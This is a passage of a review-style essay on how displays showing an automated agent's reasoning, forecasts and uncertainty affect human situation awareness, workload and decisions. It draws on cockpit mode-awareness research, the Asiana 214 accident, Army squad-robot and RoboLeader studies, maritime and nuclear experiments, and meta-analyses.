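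Pilots' speech also gives researchers evidence of mode awareness. Many crews practise calling out mode changes, with one pilot saying the new mode aloud so that the other hears it. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* notes that people in aviation consider these call-outs important to awareness of the automation. Researchers can time the call-outs from a recording and compare them with where the pilots were looking. A 2006 eye-tracking study of mode awareness by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker found that crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the annunciator.

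If crews have other ways of keeping track, a missing call-out is weak evidence that nobody knew which mode was active. A pilot who has just pressed the button for level change mode may see no point in announcing it, or may be busy talking to air traffic control. Making the call-out doesn't prove understanding, since the pilot at Bangalore could have read "open descent" aloud and still not realised that the engines would stay at idle. An experimenter would have to ask what the aircraft would do next to find out whether a pilot understood the mode.

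A second pilot should catch some of what the first one misses if the two look at different things. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot engaged, the flying pilot's average time on the main flight instrument fell from 213 seconds to 48, and the monitoring pilot's fell from 59 seconds to 40. Both pilots spent longer on the navigation display. Jarvis concludes that the monitoring pilot duplicated the flying pilot's shift of attention instead of compensating for it. The figures don't measure what either pilot knew, but they show that two people watching a machine may provide much less than twice the protection of one.

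### Making mode changes easier to see

If pilots neglect the annunciator, one remedy is to show mode changes where they already look. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested a display that drew a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when the autopilot changed a related mode. Pilots fixated more often when the display had the borders, and the researchers took this as a sign of better situation awareness. They also concluded that the design would reduce pilots' perceived workload.

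The extra fixations are weak evidence of awareness. They show that the green border drew the eye when it suddenly appeared, as intended, but not that the pilot learned which mode had taken over or what it would do. Pupil Labs' *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots' monitoring performance*, an account by the company that made the eye tracker, adds that the fixations were also shorter and that the pilots met several unexpected mode changes during a simulated landing. Shorter fixations could mean that the pilots took in the information faster, or that they glanced at the border and moved on. The researchers could have settled this by asking the pilots, just after an unexpected change, what the aircraft would do if nobody intervened.

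Any border can give only limited help to a pilot who misunderstands how a mode works. A brighter label would not have helped the 737 pilots who left the automatic throttles connected if they didn't know what the label implied.

### Asiana Flight 214

By 2008, airlines had been training crews on these systems for more than twenty years. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a US working group on flight automation as saying that incident reports still suggested crews had problems with the systems, despite major improvements in design and training. In 2013, a crew's misunderstanding of an automatic throttle contributed to a fatal accident.

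On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it was new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him. According to a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was too high, so he selected flight level change mode to descend faster. But the altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so the system began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode in which it stops controlling speed.

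The annunciator showed the change, but the NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The aircraft's speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103 before the crew tried, too late, to climb away. The tail struck a sea wall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

Investigators had good evidence of what the machine did, because the flight data recorder logged the modes, lever positions and speed with their times. They could check the pilots' knowledge against this record, but their evidence of that knowledge was limited to the voice recording, the pilots' actions and later interviews. They could establish from the voice recording that nobody called out the change to HOLD. As with the simulated flights, silence alone can't establish that nobody saw the change, and the aircraft had no eye tracker to record where the pilots looked.

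There is stronger evidence of what the captain believed about the system. He told investigators that he had expected the automatic throttle to maintain the speed, and he left the levers at idle, which is consistent with that belief. The NTSB attributed the accidental loss of speed control partly to his faulty mental model of the automation, and criticised both Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the system poorly. Given what he believed, he might have read the word "HOLD" without alarm. An interview after a crash is still imperfect evidence, because the pilot knows how the flight ended and has had time to look for an explanation.

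The crew could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD, because the falling speed was on the display in front of them. The NTSB listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes, separately from the unintended change of mode, and named fatigue as a contributing factor. An investigation of one accident can't show how much each of these mattered, or how many other crews missed the same annunciation and landed safely because somebody was watching the speed.

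## Experiments with a simulated squad robot and a route-planning agent

In a simulator, researchers can give people different displays and ask them all the same questions to see which display helps them understand more. Accident investigators can't make this comparison because they can't rerun the flight with a better display. From 2014 onwards, the US Army Research Laboratory ran such experiments with its simulated squad robot, the Autonomous Squad Member. It also ran experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommends routes for a convoy.

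### Three displays and eight questions

For the first squad-robot experiment, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. The students watched a small vehicle icon move along a fixed path across a map. They couldn't steer it or correct it. Each group had a different display:

- The status display had four icons, for the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon was green, yellow or red.
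- The reasons display added coloured zones to the map. A red zone meant possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and a green one meant supporting fire, clear communications or easy ground.
- The forecast display added a second set of icons, which predicted the robot's resources at the end of the route. It also faded any zone that was uncertain.

The label "reasons" overstates what the coloured zones showed. A student who saw the robot cross a red zone could work out why a resource had fallen, but nothing on the map explained why the robot had taken that route.

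The students answered each of eight questions three times in each of six scenarios. Their score on a question was the share of the correct choices they picked, averaged over the 18 times they answered it.

| Question | Status | Reasons | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Which resources fell last? | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Which resource should worry the robot least? | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
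| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The questions were always the same, so they probably prompted people to watch for the answers, as in Sarter and Woods's simulator study. The question about stops is odd because it tests memory of the experiment rather than knowledge of the robot.

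### Questions that only one display can answer

The largest differences in the table are in the last three rows, but Boyce and colleagues left those questions out when they compared all three groups. The status display didn't contain the answers, and they decided it was unfair to mark students down for that. They also dropped the question about stops because its scores were much more spread out in one group than in the others, which violated an assumption of their statistical test. On the four remaining questions, the mean scores were 0.782 for the status group, 0.784 for the reasons group and 0.760 for the forecast group. Across all eight questions, the means are about 0.63, 0.80 and 0.78. The extra information therefore appears to have helped a great deal when all eight questions are counted, but not when only those four are.

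Both choices have flaws. The gap between 0.31 and 0.86 mostly shows that people can't report what they haven't been shown. But the reasons display was meant to let people know why the robot was losing resources, and a comparison without that question can't detect whether it did. The four shared questions can only show whether the coloured zones helped or hindered the students in following what was on everyone's screen.

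In Pew's terms, attainable awareness of why resources fell was close to zero with the status display. With the reasons display, the attainable score was 1 and the students actually scored 0.86. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from attainable awareness, which the researchers could have worked out by looking at the two screens. They needed the experiment to find out that students would miss about one answer in seven with the information in front of them.

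Even the figure of 0.31 is hard to interpret. Boyce and colleagues mention that the correct answer for information missing from the display would have been "I don't know". Their published scores probably follow a rule like this, because the status group scored 0.61 on the number of visible hazard zones. Those students saw no zones and could hardly have guessed the true number that often. Their scores on this question also varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.41), as they would if some students always gave the credited answer and others always guessed. If the same rule applied to the question about why resources fell, then 0.31 is how often the status group admitted that they didn't know and 0.86 is how often the reasons group knew the answer, so the two figures would not be on the same scale.

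An experimenter could avoid the problem by making the fact available to everyone and varying only how easy it is to find. In the squad-robot task, for example, all three groups could have heard about the shelling by radio, with only some of them also seeing it on the map. The experimenter could also ask about something that people with the simpler display could infer. A student who had seen the battery icon change twice in quick succession might reasonably expect it to change again, and the coloured zones would make that prediction easier. If neither is practical, it's best to report scores separately for questions that can be answered from only one display, and to treat those scores as a test of whether people read and remembered what was on it.

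Boyce and colleagues also report the result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that the questions revealed no significant differences among the displays, but in the body they report a significant one (p = 0.014). That figure comes from a multivariate test, which compares the groups on all four shared questions at once and is sensitive to any difference in the pattern of scores, including one in which each group does best on different questions. The table shows roughly that pattern, with the status group best on two of the four questions and the other groups on one each. The researchers found nothing significant when they compared pairs of groups on single questions. They took the overall result as partial support for their prediction that awareness would increase with each level of information, but a difference in pattern doesn't show that awareness increased, and the means on those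 questions were almost flat.

The experiment also could not have shown that forecasts help people anticipate what the robot will do, because none of the eight questions listed in the appendix asks about the future. Boyce and colleagues compared only the reasons and forecast groups on six of the questions and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.978).

The forecast group may not have paid much attention to the forecasts. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of its 15 members named the current status icons and nobody named the predicted ones. Only three mentioned the coloured zones, compared with 11 in the reasons group. Yet the two groups answered the hazard questions about equally well, so the forecast group must have been looking at the zones. People's reports of what they found useful are evidently an imperfect guide to what they used.

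Workload ratings averaged 38, 37 and 41 out of 100 and did not differ significantly. On one questionnaire, trust rose during the session only in the reasons group, from 57.2 to 60.7. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot.

### Forecasts with and without uncertainty

The forecast display had added both predictions and signs of uncertainty, so nobody could tell whether one had cancelled out the benefit of the other. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how the laboratory separated them in its second year of experiments. It redesigned the display as a small panel that a soldier could read at a glance, and made four versions. The simplest showed the robot's current action. The others added, in turn, the most important factor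 in its planning, the resources it expected to use, and its uncertainty about that forecast. For example, a solid square beside the battery symbol meant that the robot would certainly lose one unit of energy, and a faded square next to it meant that it might lose another.

This time every participant used all four versions. Comparing people with themselves makes a study more sensitive because it removes differences in ability between groups. But people may carry over what they learn. Someone who has already seen why the robot makes detours may be able to guess the reason later from a display that doesn't show it.

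*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) reports that people kept track of the situation best, and trusted the robot most, when the display included predicted outcomes as well as actions and reasons. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) gives more detail. The 60 participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot, which is closer to a soldier's job than watching an icon. They were again more aware of the robot and trusted it more with the fuller displays, and neither paper reports a difference in workload. Cha and colleagues cite both papers for the same second-year experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

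The gain from forecasts could have the same explanation as the gap between 0.31 and 0.86. If some questions asked what resources the robot expected to lose, only people who were shown the forecasts could have read the answer off the screen. Chen and colleagues described in 2018 an improvement on questions about the robot's reasons. That improvement is better evidence, because the reasons were already on the screen before the designers added the forecasts.

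The experiment found no further benefit from showing uncertainty in this task. Cha and colleagues write that adding it seemed to lose the gains from the forecasts, because the version with forecasts beat both simpler versions, while the version with forecasts and uncertainty did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since one display can narrowly pass a significance test while a nearly identical one narrowly fails it, and they report no direct comparison between these two.

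The participants also had little use for the uncertainty information, since they only monitored the robot. In another project that Cha and colleagues describe, an operator had to choose between two plans for defending a military base with unmanned vehicles, and showing uncertainty did improve performance. That display explained in words what the agent was uncertain about, whereas a faded square leaves the operator to work this out.

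### A robot that misreads its own squad

Julia Wright and colleagues introduced robot errors in the laboratory's third squad-robot study. Cha and colleagues described its design in 2019, before the study was finished. In the unreliable conditions, the robot sometimes misinterprets what the soldiers are doing. For example, when the squad gets down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot responds as if they were under fire. The study also varies the display, whose fuller version has a second panel showing the logic underlying the robot's goal, reason and forecast. That logic might be based on something the robot has perceived, such as soldiers lying down or a loud noise, or on an internal priority such as saving energy.

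The answer key for such a study has to separate the robot's beliefs from the facts. An operator who answers "because the squad is under fire" is right about what the robot believes but wrong about the squad, so the experimenter needs to ask about each separately. The fuller display ought to help operators distinguish the two. If it shows that the robot has detected soldiers lying down but no loud noise, the operator can see why the robot reached the wrong conclusion.

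### RoboLeader and its bad advice

In the RoboLeader experiments, participants had to decide whether to follow an agent's advice, some of which was wrong, whereas participants in the first squad-robot study did not have to act on what they knew. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of these experiments, each with 60 participants in three groups of 20.

Participants supervised a convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. As the convoy neared a possible hazard, such as a bomb or thick fog, RoboLeader recommended a detour and the participant accepted or rejected it. Of the 18 recommendations over three missions, 12 were right and six were wrong, for example because the commander had already sent a message that the hazard was gone. Participants could make every decision correctly from the map and the commander's messages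 alone. But they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from headquarters, which made it tempting to accept recommendations without checking them.

One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as a potential bomb on the route. The last group saw the reason and how many hours earlier the hazard had been reported. The map showed hazards only on the current route in the first experiment, but also on the detour in the second. RoboLeader's explanations were much longer in the second experiment and described how it had weighed each hazard.

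Wright and colleagues wanted to know whether reasons would reduce complacency, which here means relying on a machine without checking it. They measured it by counting how many wrong recommendations people accepted. Dividing their average counts by the number of recommendations gives these error rates:

| Type of error | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
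| Experiment 1: accepted a wrong recommendation | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Experiment 1: rejected a right one | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: accepted a wrong recommendation | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Experiment 2: rejected a right one | 31% | 32% | 26% |

In the first experiment, people who were not given the reason accepted slightly more than half of the bad advice, and six of them accepted all of it. With the reason, people accepted about a fifth of the bad advice and rejected hardly any more of the good advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This is probably because they could tell from the reason what to check. Someone who reads that the detour is due to a potential bomb, and remembers the commander saying that the bomb was a false alarm, can see that RoboLeader's information is out of date.

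Participants may not always have been complacent when they accepted bad advice. In the first experiment, the researchers had told them that the detour would be at least as safe as the original route, and the map gave no information about the detour, so accepting was sensible for anyone who wasn't sure. Wright and colleagues tried to separate complacency from honest mistakes by timing the decisions, on the theory that complacent people decide quickly. But the group that accepted bad advice least often also accepted it fastest (6.1 seconds, compared with about 8 in the others), so speed alone evidently isn't a reliable sign of complacency.

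Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think that it made the situation ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent. A participant who learns that a report is six hours old has reason to doubt it but can't tell whether the bomb is still there. The extra detail may instead have made RoboLeader seem more thorough and its advice more believable. The researchers didn't ask participants what the age of a report implied for the recommendation, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

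In the second experiment, the differences between groups in how much bad advice they accepted were small and not significant. People who saw no reasons accepted far less bad advice than their counterparts in the first experiment, presumably because they could compare the two routes themselves. But they also rejected nearly a third of the good advice, compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment, and made slightly fewer correct decisions on average (13.2 out of 18, compared with 14.1). Someone who accepted all the advice would have made 12 correct decisions. Counting only the bad advice accepted would make these people look much less complacent, but most of the change was that they rejected more advice of both kinds. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different participants and differed in more than one way.

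In the first experiment, the group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least, giving it an average rating of 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age of the reports gave it an average of 62. A designer who relied on this questionnaire would have chosen the display that led people to accept more than twice as much bad advice.

### What the convoy supervisors knew

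Wright and colleagues asked 54 awareness questions in each session, 18 at each of Endsley's levels, and almost none concerned RoboLeader. The perception questions were about the surroundings, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. The comprehension question was always why the convoy was on its current route, and the projection question was how safe that route would be. The researchers never asked why RoboLeader had made a recommendation or what it would recommend next. The experiment therefore shows that seeing an agent's reasons can improve people's decisions, but not that people who saw the reasons knew more about the agent.

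The comprehension question is at least a fairer test than the one about the squad robot's resources. The hazard that explained the route appeared as an icon on everyone's map, so even people who got no reasons from RoboLeader could answer. In the first experiment they averaged 11.4, compared with 13.2 for the group that saw reasons and 11.2 for the group that also saw the age of the reports, but these differences were not significant.

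The people who saw the age of the reports scored best on perception and projection, but they accepted more than twice as much bad advice as the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that this group was paying attention to their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. If so, an experimenter who measured only their awareness of the surroundings would have concluded that the fullest display was best.

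Eye tracking added little in the first experiment. The researchers had complete recordings for only 12 people in each group, and used them to estimate mental effort from pupil size and the number and length of fixations. None of these differed significantly between the groups, and neither did the workload questionnaire. The eye measures were also averaged over whole missions. Recording whether people looked at particular items, as the autopilot researchers had done with annunciations, could have shown whether they read RoboLeader's reason, or the age of the report, before accepting a bad detour.

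## Trained operators and pooled results: does transparency help, and what does it cost?

The first squad-robot experiment tested college students, who knew little about how such a robot should behave. Trained operators may use an agent's explanations differently. A ship's navigator has years of practice deciding which vessel should give way, and so may find the reasons for a computer's manoeuvre easier to check, or may learn nothing new from them.

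### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters (the data it works from).

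Navigators had also helped design the displays. According to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators for a goal-directed task analysis, then developed the interface in workshops with five. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes separate layers for what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. With separate layers, a navigator can in principle tell whether the system has missed a vessel or has detected it but misjudged the danger.

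Navigators had better situation awareness with the more transparent displays, and the researchers found no increase in mental workload. But navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Whichever display they had, complex traffic increased their workload, slowed them down and reduced their awareness, except at Endsley's second level, comprehension. There, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, so navigators could still follow the system's reasoning in heavy traffic.

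That exception makes sense. Any navigator can guess why a ship turns to starboard when one ferry is nearby. With six vessels nearby, several could explain the turn, so a display that marks the relevant one saves the navigator from guessing. Some of the gain may still come from questions that only the fuller displays could answer, as in the first squad-robot experiment. This problem is probably smaller here, because a trained navigator can infer a good deal from the traffic and the collision rules.

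The extra reading time may not matter to a supervisor who has ten minutes before two ships meet, but it could matter a great deal to one who has thirty seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, also involving van de Merwe, with less favourable results. The researchers added labels, diagrams and simulations in layers to a simulator display, and used SAGAT to measure the awareness of nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but adding layers did not raise awareness at every level. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A navigator who waits to see what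 the system does may be a poor safeguard against a bad plan, even if they can describe that plan perfectly.

### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two studied automation of individual components, such as a controller or a protection system. In the third, the automation took over the operating procedures and ran the plant itself, which made it much more like an agent.

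More detail on these experiments appears in a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In the component experiments, the transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. In the third experiment, crews monitored a cold start-up of the plant, and the transparent version had two extra displays listing what the agent had done and was doing. The results were as follows:

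| | Experiment 1: components | Experiment 2: components | Experiment 3: whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No difference (SART) | Higher when spoken feedback also gave the cause of a failure (SART) | No difference (Process Overview Measure) |
| Workload | Lower | Lower | No difference |
| Performance | Faster responses, more problems detected | Faster responses, more problems detected | Fewer problems detected, fewer checks made |

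Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the benefits of transparency may not extend to agents. That caution is reasonable, but the third experiment changed several things at once: the automation did more, the extra information was on separate screens, and the researchers measured awareness differently. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. Crews without those screens had to work out what was happening from the plant's own readings, where the first signs of trouble would appear. If the separate screens did distract the crews, the same information might have done less harm beside the equipment it described.

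The third experiment also provides little evidence about operators' awareness of the agent. The Process Overview Measure tests what operators know about the plant, so a crew could have learned a lot about the agent from the new screens without scoring any higher.

### Advice about uncrewed vehicles

Other experiments asked people to accept or reject an agent's plan. Two of the best known came from the US military's IMPACT project, in which participants chose between an agent's plans for defending a base with land, air and sea vehicles. Mercado and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), varied how much the agent revealed and measured performance, trust and workload. Stowers and colleagues ran a similar study. People chose more accurately with the more transparent displays, and the researchers found no increase in workload.

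Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that neither team reported any measure of situation awareness, and that Mercado's trust results held only for certain blocks of the data. The IMPACT studies are therefore good evidence that a display can improve decisions, but we can only infer what the operators understood about the agent.

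*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a larger experiment of this kind with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain could alter a vehicle's figures. An automated recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time.

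Each student did half the missions with a display that showed how the recommender weighed the three factors. For the other half, the display also showed which conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle. With this fuller display, students accepted more of the good advice and were better at telling good advice from bad. They also made correct decisions faster, and rated their workload lower and their trust higher.

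The drop in workload makes sense because the fuller display left students with less to calculate, even though it gave them more to read. With the simpler display, they had to find the relevant conditions on the map and adjust all the figures themselves.

The experiment also varied the recommender's stated confidence between "somewhat" and "highly" confident. This had no overall benefit. When the stated confidence was lower, students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, and they took longer to decide.

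### Why accuracy and awareness can come apart

In experiments like these, people can make more correct decisions just by agreeing more often, because most of the advice is right. Suppose a student does 200 missions with a recommender that is right in 150 of them:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler display | 120 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 150 of 200 |
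| Fuller display | 135 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 155 of 200 |

The student is now more accurate but accepts 30 pieces of bad advice instead of 20. A probe about what the recommender had overlooked might well show that the student knew less about the recommender than before.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree. Most of the gain came from accepting good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from good advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) counts less checking of the automation and faster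 decisions as benefits, but whether they are depends on what people would have found if they had checked.

Accuracy can also genuinely improve without any change in awareness scores. A student who reads that rain will slow the blue vehicle can use the fact at once and forget it by the next mission, so a freeze probe a minute later would miss it even though it had helped the student decide. The probes may also cover something other than the agent, as in the RoboLeader experiments, where almost none of the questions were about it.

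The reverse happens when people know more but can't use it. A passenger may understand why a self-driving car is braking but have no decision to make. An operator may understand the agent's reasons without knowing that one of them is out of date, or may spot the mistake too late to correct it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the information in a vehicle display from the recommendation that usually comes with it. People seemed to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. Perhaps the recommendation gave them a specific claim to check, whereas without it they had to solve the whole problem themselves.

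### What a self-rating adds up

One study in the 2022 review used both a probe (SAGAT) and a self-rating (SART) in a task where a helicopter crew worked with uncrewed aircraft. When the display added the agent's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainties, SAGAT scores rose but SART ratings did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues think SART may reflect confidence more than awareness, as the F-15 pilots' self-ratings seemed to.

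There is a further problem with SART, which comes from its formula:

SART = understanding + supply − demand

Understanding is how well people think they grasped the situation, supply is how much attention they had available, and demand is how much the situation required of them. Someone who rates these at 15, 15 and 12 scores 15 + 15 − 12 = 18. If a new display makes the task feel easier, so that demand falls to 7, the score rises to 23 even though the person's rating of their understanding hasn't changed.

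This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 22 students assign uncrewed vehicles to missions and monitor the positioning of vessels. When the two agents explained more, the average SART score rose from 17.5 to 22.6, workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 42 to 36 out of 100, and accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent. But the researchers reported only the total SART score, and a fall in demand alone could account for a rise of five points. As in the study of 131 students, the fuller display also did part of the students' work, by showing the calculation behind each vehicle's score and helping to diagnose abnormal readings on the vessels.

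*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) has the same overlap. It reports that workload consistently correlated with SART's demand ratings and suggests that a stable mechanism links awareness and workload. But the workload questionnaire and SART both ask people how demanding the task was, which probably explains much of the correlation.

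Studies with probes don't consistently show better or worse results for transparency than studies with self-ratings. Probes showed a gain in the helicopter task and an uneven result in the simulator study by Madsen and colleagues, while self-ratings with SART showed a gain in one nuclear experiment and none in another. If SART rises and workload falls in the same experiment, the two results are not independent evidence of a benefit.

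### What the reviews found

In their 2022 review, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. Five of the nine reported some improvement. Two of these, both on how uncrewed aircraft communicate what they can do, found that situation awareness improved overall. A third found better comprehension and projection in people monitoring a squad robot. The other two, a helicopter study and a nuclear study, had mixed results. The remaining four of the nine found no effect.

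The reviewers see a promising overall trend, but 12 of the 17 studies used people without relevant expertise, typically students. Of the four studies the reviewers count as using experts, two used ordinary car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

Earlier reviews had less evidence. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft again covered five experiments. It found emerging evidence that transparency helped people use automation more accurately, only potential evidence that it improved their awareness, and a possible increase in workload, indicated by pupil size in one study.

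Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe thought it premature to call the SAT model validated. Researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, sometimes within one laboratory, so a result for "Level 2" in one study might not apply to "Level 2" in another. They also dismissed the squad robot's effects on awareness as small, but the effect sizes they printed (η² of 0.6 to 0.7) would mean the display accounted for most of the variation in scores. They probably meant 0.06 to 0.07.

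A meta-analysis should do better than counting studies for and against, because it combines their effect sizes and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) published one, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reports that it covered 81 studies and describes its statistical claims as partial. The paper on the 2024 experiment with 131 students cites the meta-analysis and the two narrative reviews as evidence that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or raising their workload.

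Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis led her to a different conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, of which 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. In one comparison of ten studies, described in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she could not conclude that transparency improved task performance on average. She sees little evidence that this holds as a general principle.

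Her result doesn't settle the question of awareness, because in 2023 she analysed only task performance. Transparency may also help some people with some tasks while the average effect stays close to zero. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), for example, reports that transparency made people with better control of their attention more accurate but did nothing for the rest. Designers need to know how much the effect varies as well as its average, because a display that usually helps may still do harm in a new system.

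*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* suggests one reason for such variation. This meta-analysis combines 265 effect sizes and finds that, of seven factors associated with awareness, task type has the strongest association. That is a good reason not to attribute a difference between a navigator's and a drone pilot's awareness scores to their displays, although the meta-analysis did not test transparency itself.

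### Is transparency free?

Most studies in the 2022 review found that transparency either left workload unchanged or reduced it. Only two found an increase. In one, people looked at a squad robot's display for longer stretches when it showed more information. In the other, people supervised a robot in a maze, and the increase on the NASA-TLX came mainly from the question about physical demand. The researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work, which would suggest that the questionnaire is a poor measure of reading effort.

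A workload rating is a judgment of how hard the work felt, and work that takes longer doesn't necessarily feel harder. A navigator who reads a display for twenty seconds instead of ten may work at the same comfortable pace and give the same rating, but has ten fewer seconds to look at anything else. The 34 navigators took longer to understand the displays that included reasoning, so their better awareness could have come with less time to look at other things, without any change in their workload ratings.

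Transparency gives people more to read, but most studies of automated advice have found that it either speeds up decisions or doesn't affect their speed, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. People decide sooner if the display saves them a calculation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to assess advice about uncrewed vehicles. Transparency improved their accuracy, but it did not make up for the harm done by the shorter limit.

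Small samples make it easy to miss a drawback of transparency, such as higher workload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports needing 73 people, each using both displays, for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one previously seen for accuracy (0.43 standard deviations). By the same calculation, a study with 34 people would detect an effect that large about 68 per cent of the time. Two separate groups of 15, as in the first squad-robot experiment, would detect it only about 20 per cent of the time. Taking many measurements from each person can improve these chances, but an effect on workload could also be smaller than 0.43 standard deviations, and so harder to detect.

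Failing to find a significant difference in workload doesn't show that workload is unchanged, even in a fairly large study. Suppose 34 people rate their workload two points higher, on average, with a transparent display, and the standard deviation of their individual changes is 15 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7, so the result is not significant, yet the true increase could easily be five points. To show that there was no meaningful increase, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large an increase they could tolerate, then show that the whole interval lay below it.

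Transparency had drawbacks in a recent experiment by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four US Army aviators handled four computer tasks at once while an automated system offered to take over some of the work, or took it over without asking, when it estimated that they were overloaded. One version of the display showed the system's state and rationale, and the other hid them. The researchers combined workload ratings with measures of performance and physiology, such as pupil size, and found higher workload with the transparent display (p = 0.002). They also assessed awareness with measures including SAGAT, SART and eye movements, and found better comprehension and projection with the display that hid this information.

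The aviators' results may differ from the navigators' because the aviators also had four other tasks. Every glance at the system's rationale took time from one of them. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so extra information about it was relevant by definition. The aviators' workload measure also included performance, so it could detect added workload that a questionnaire alone might have missed.

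Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the rationale by default and letting pilots call it up. They did not test such a display, and it would help only pilots who realised there was something to ask about.

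## Freeze-probe tests with learned teammates and robot fleets

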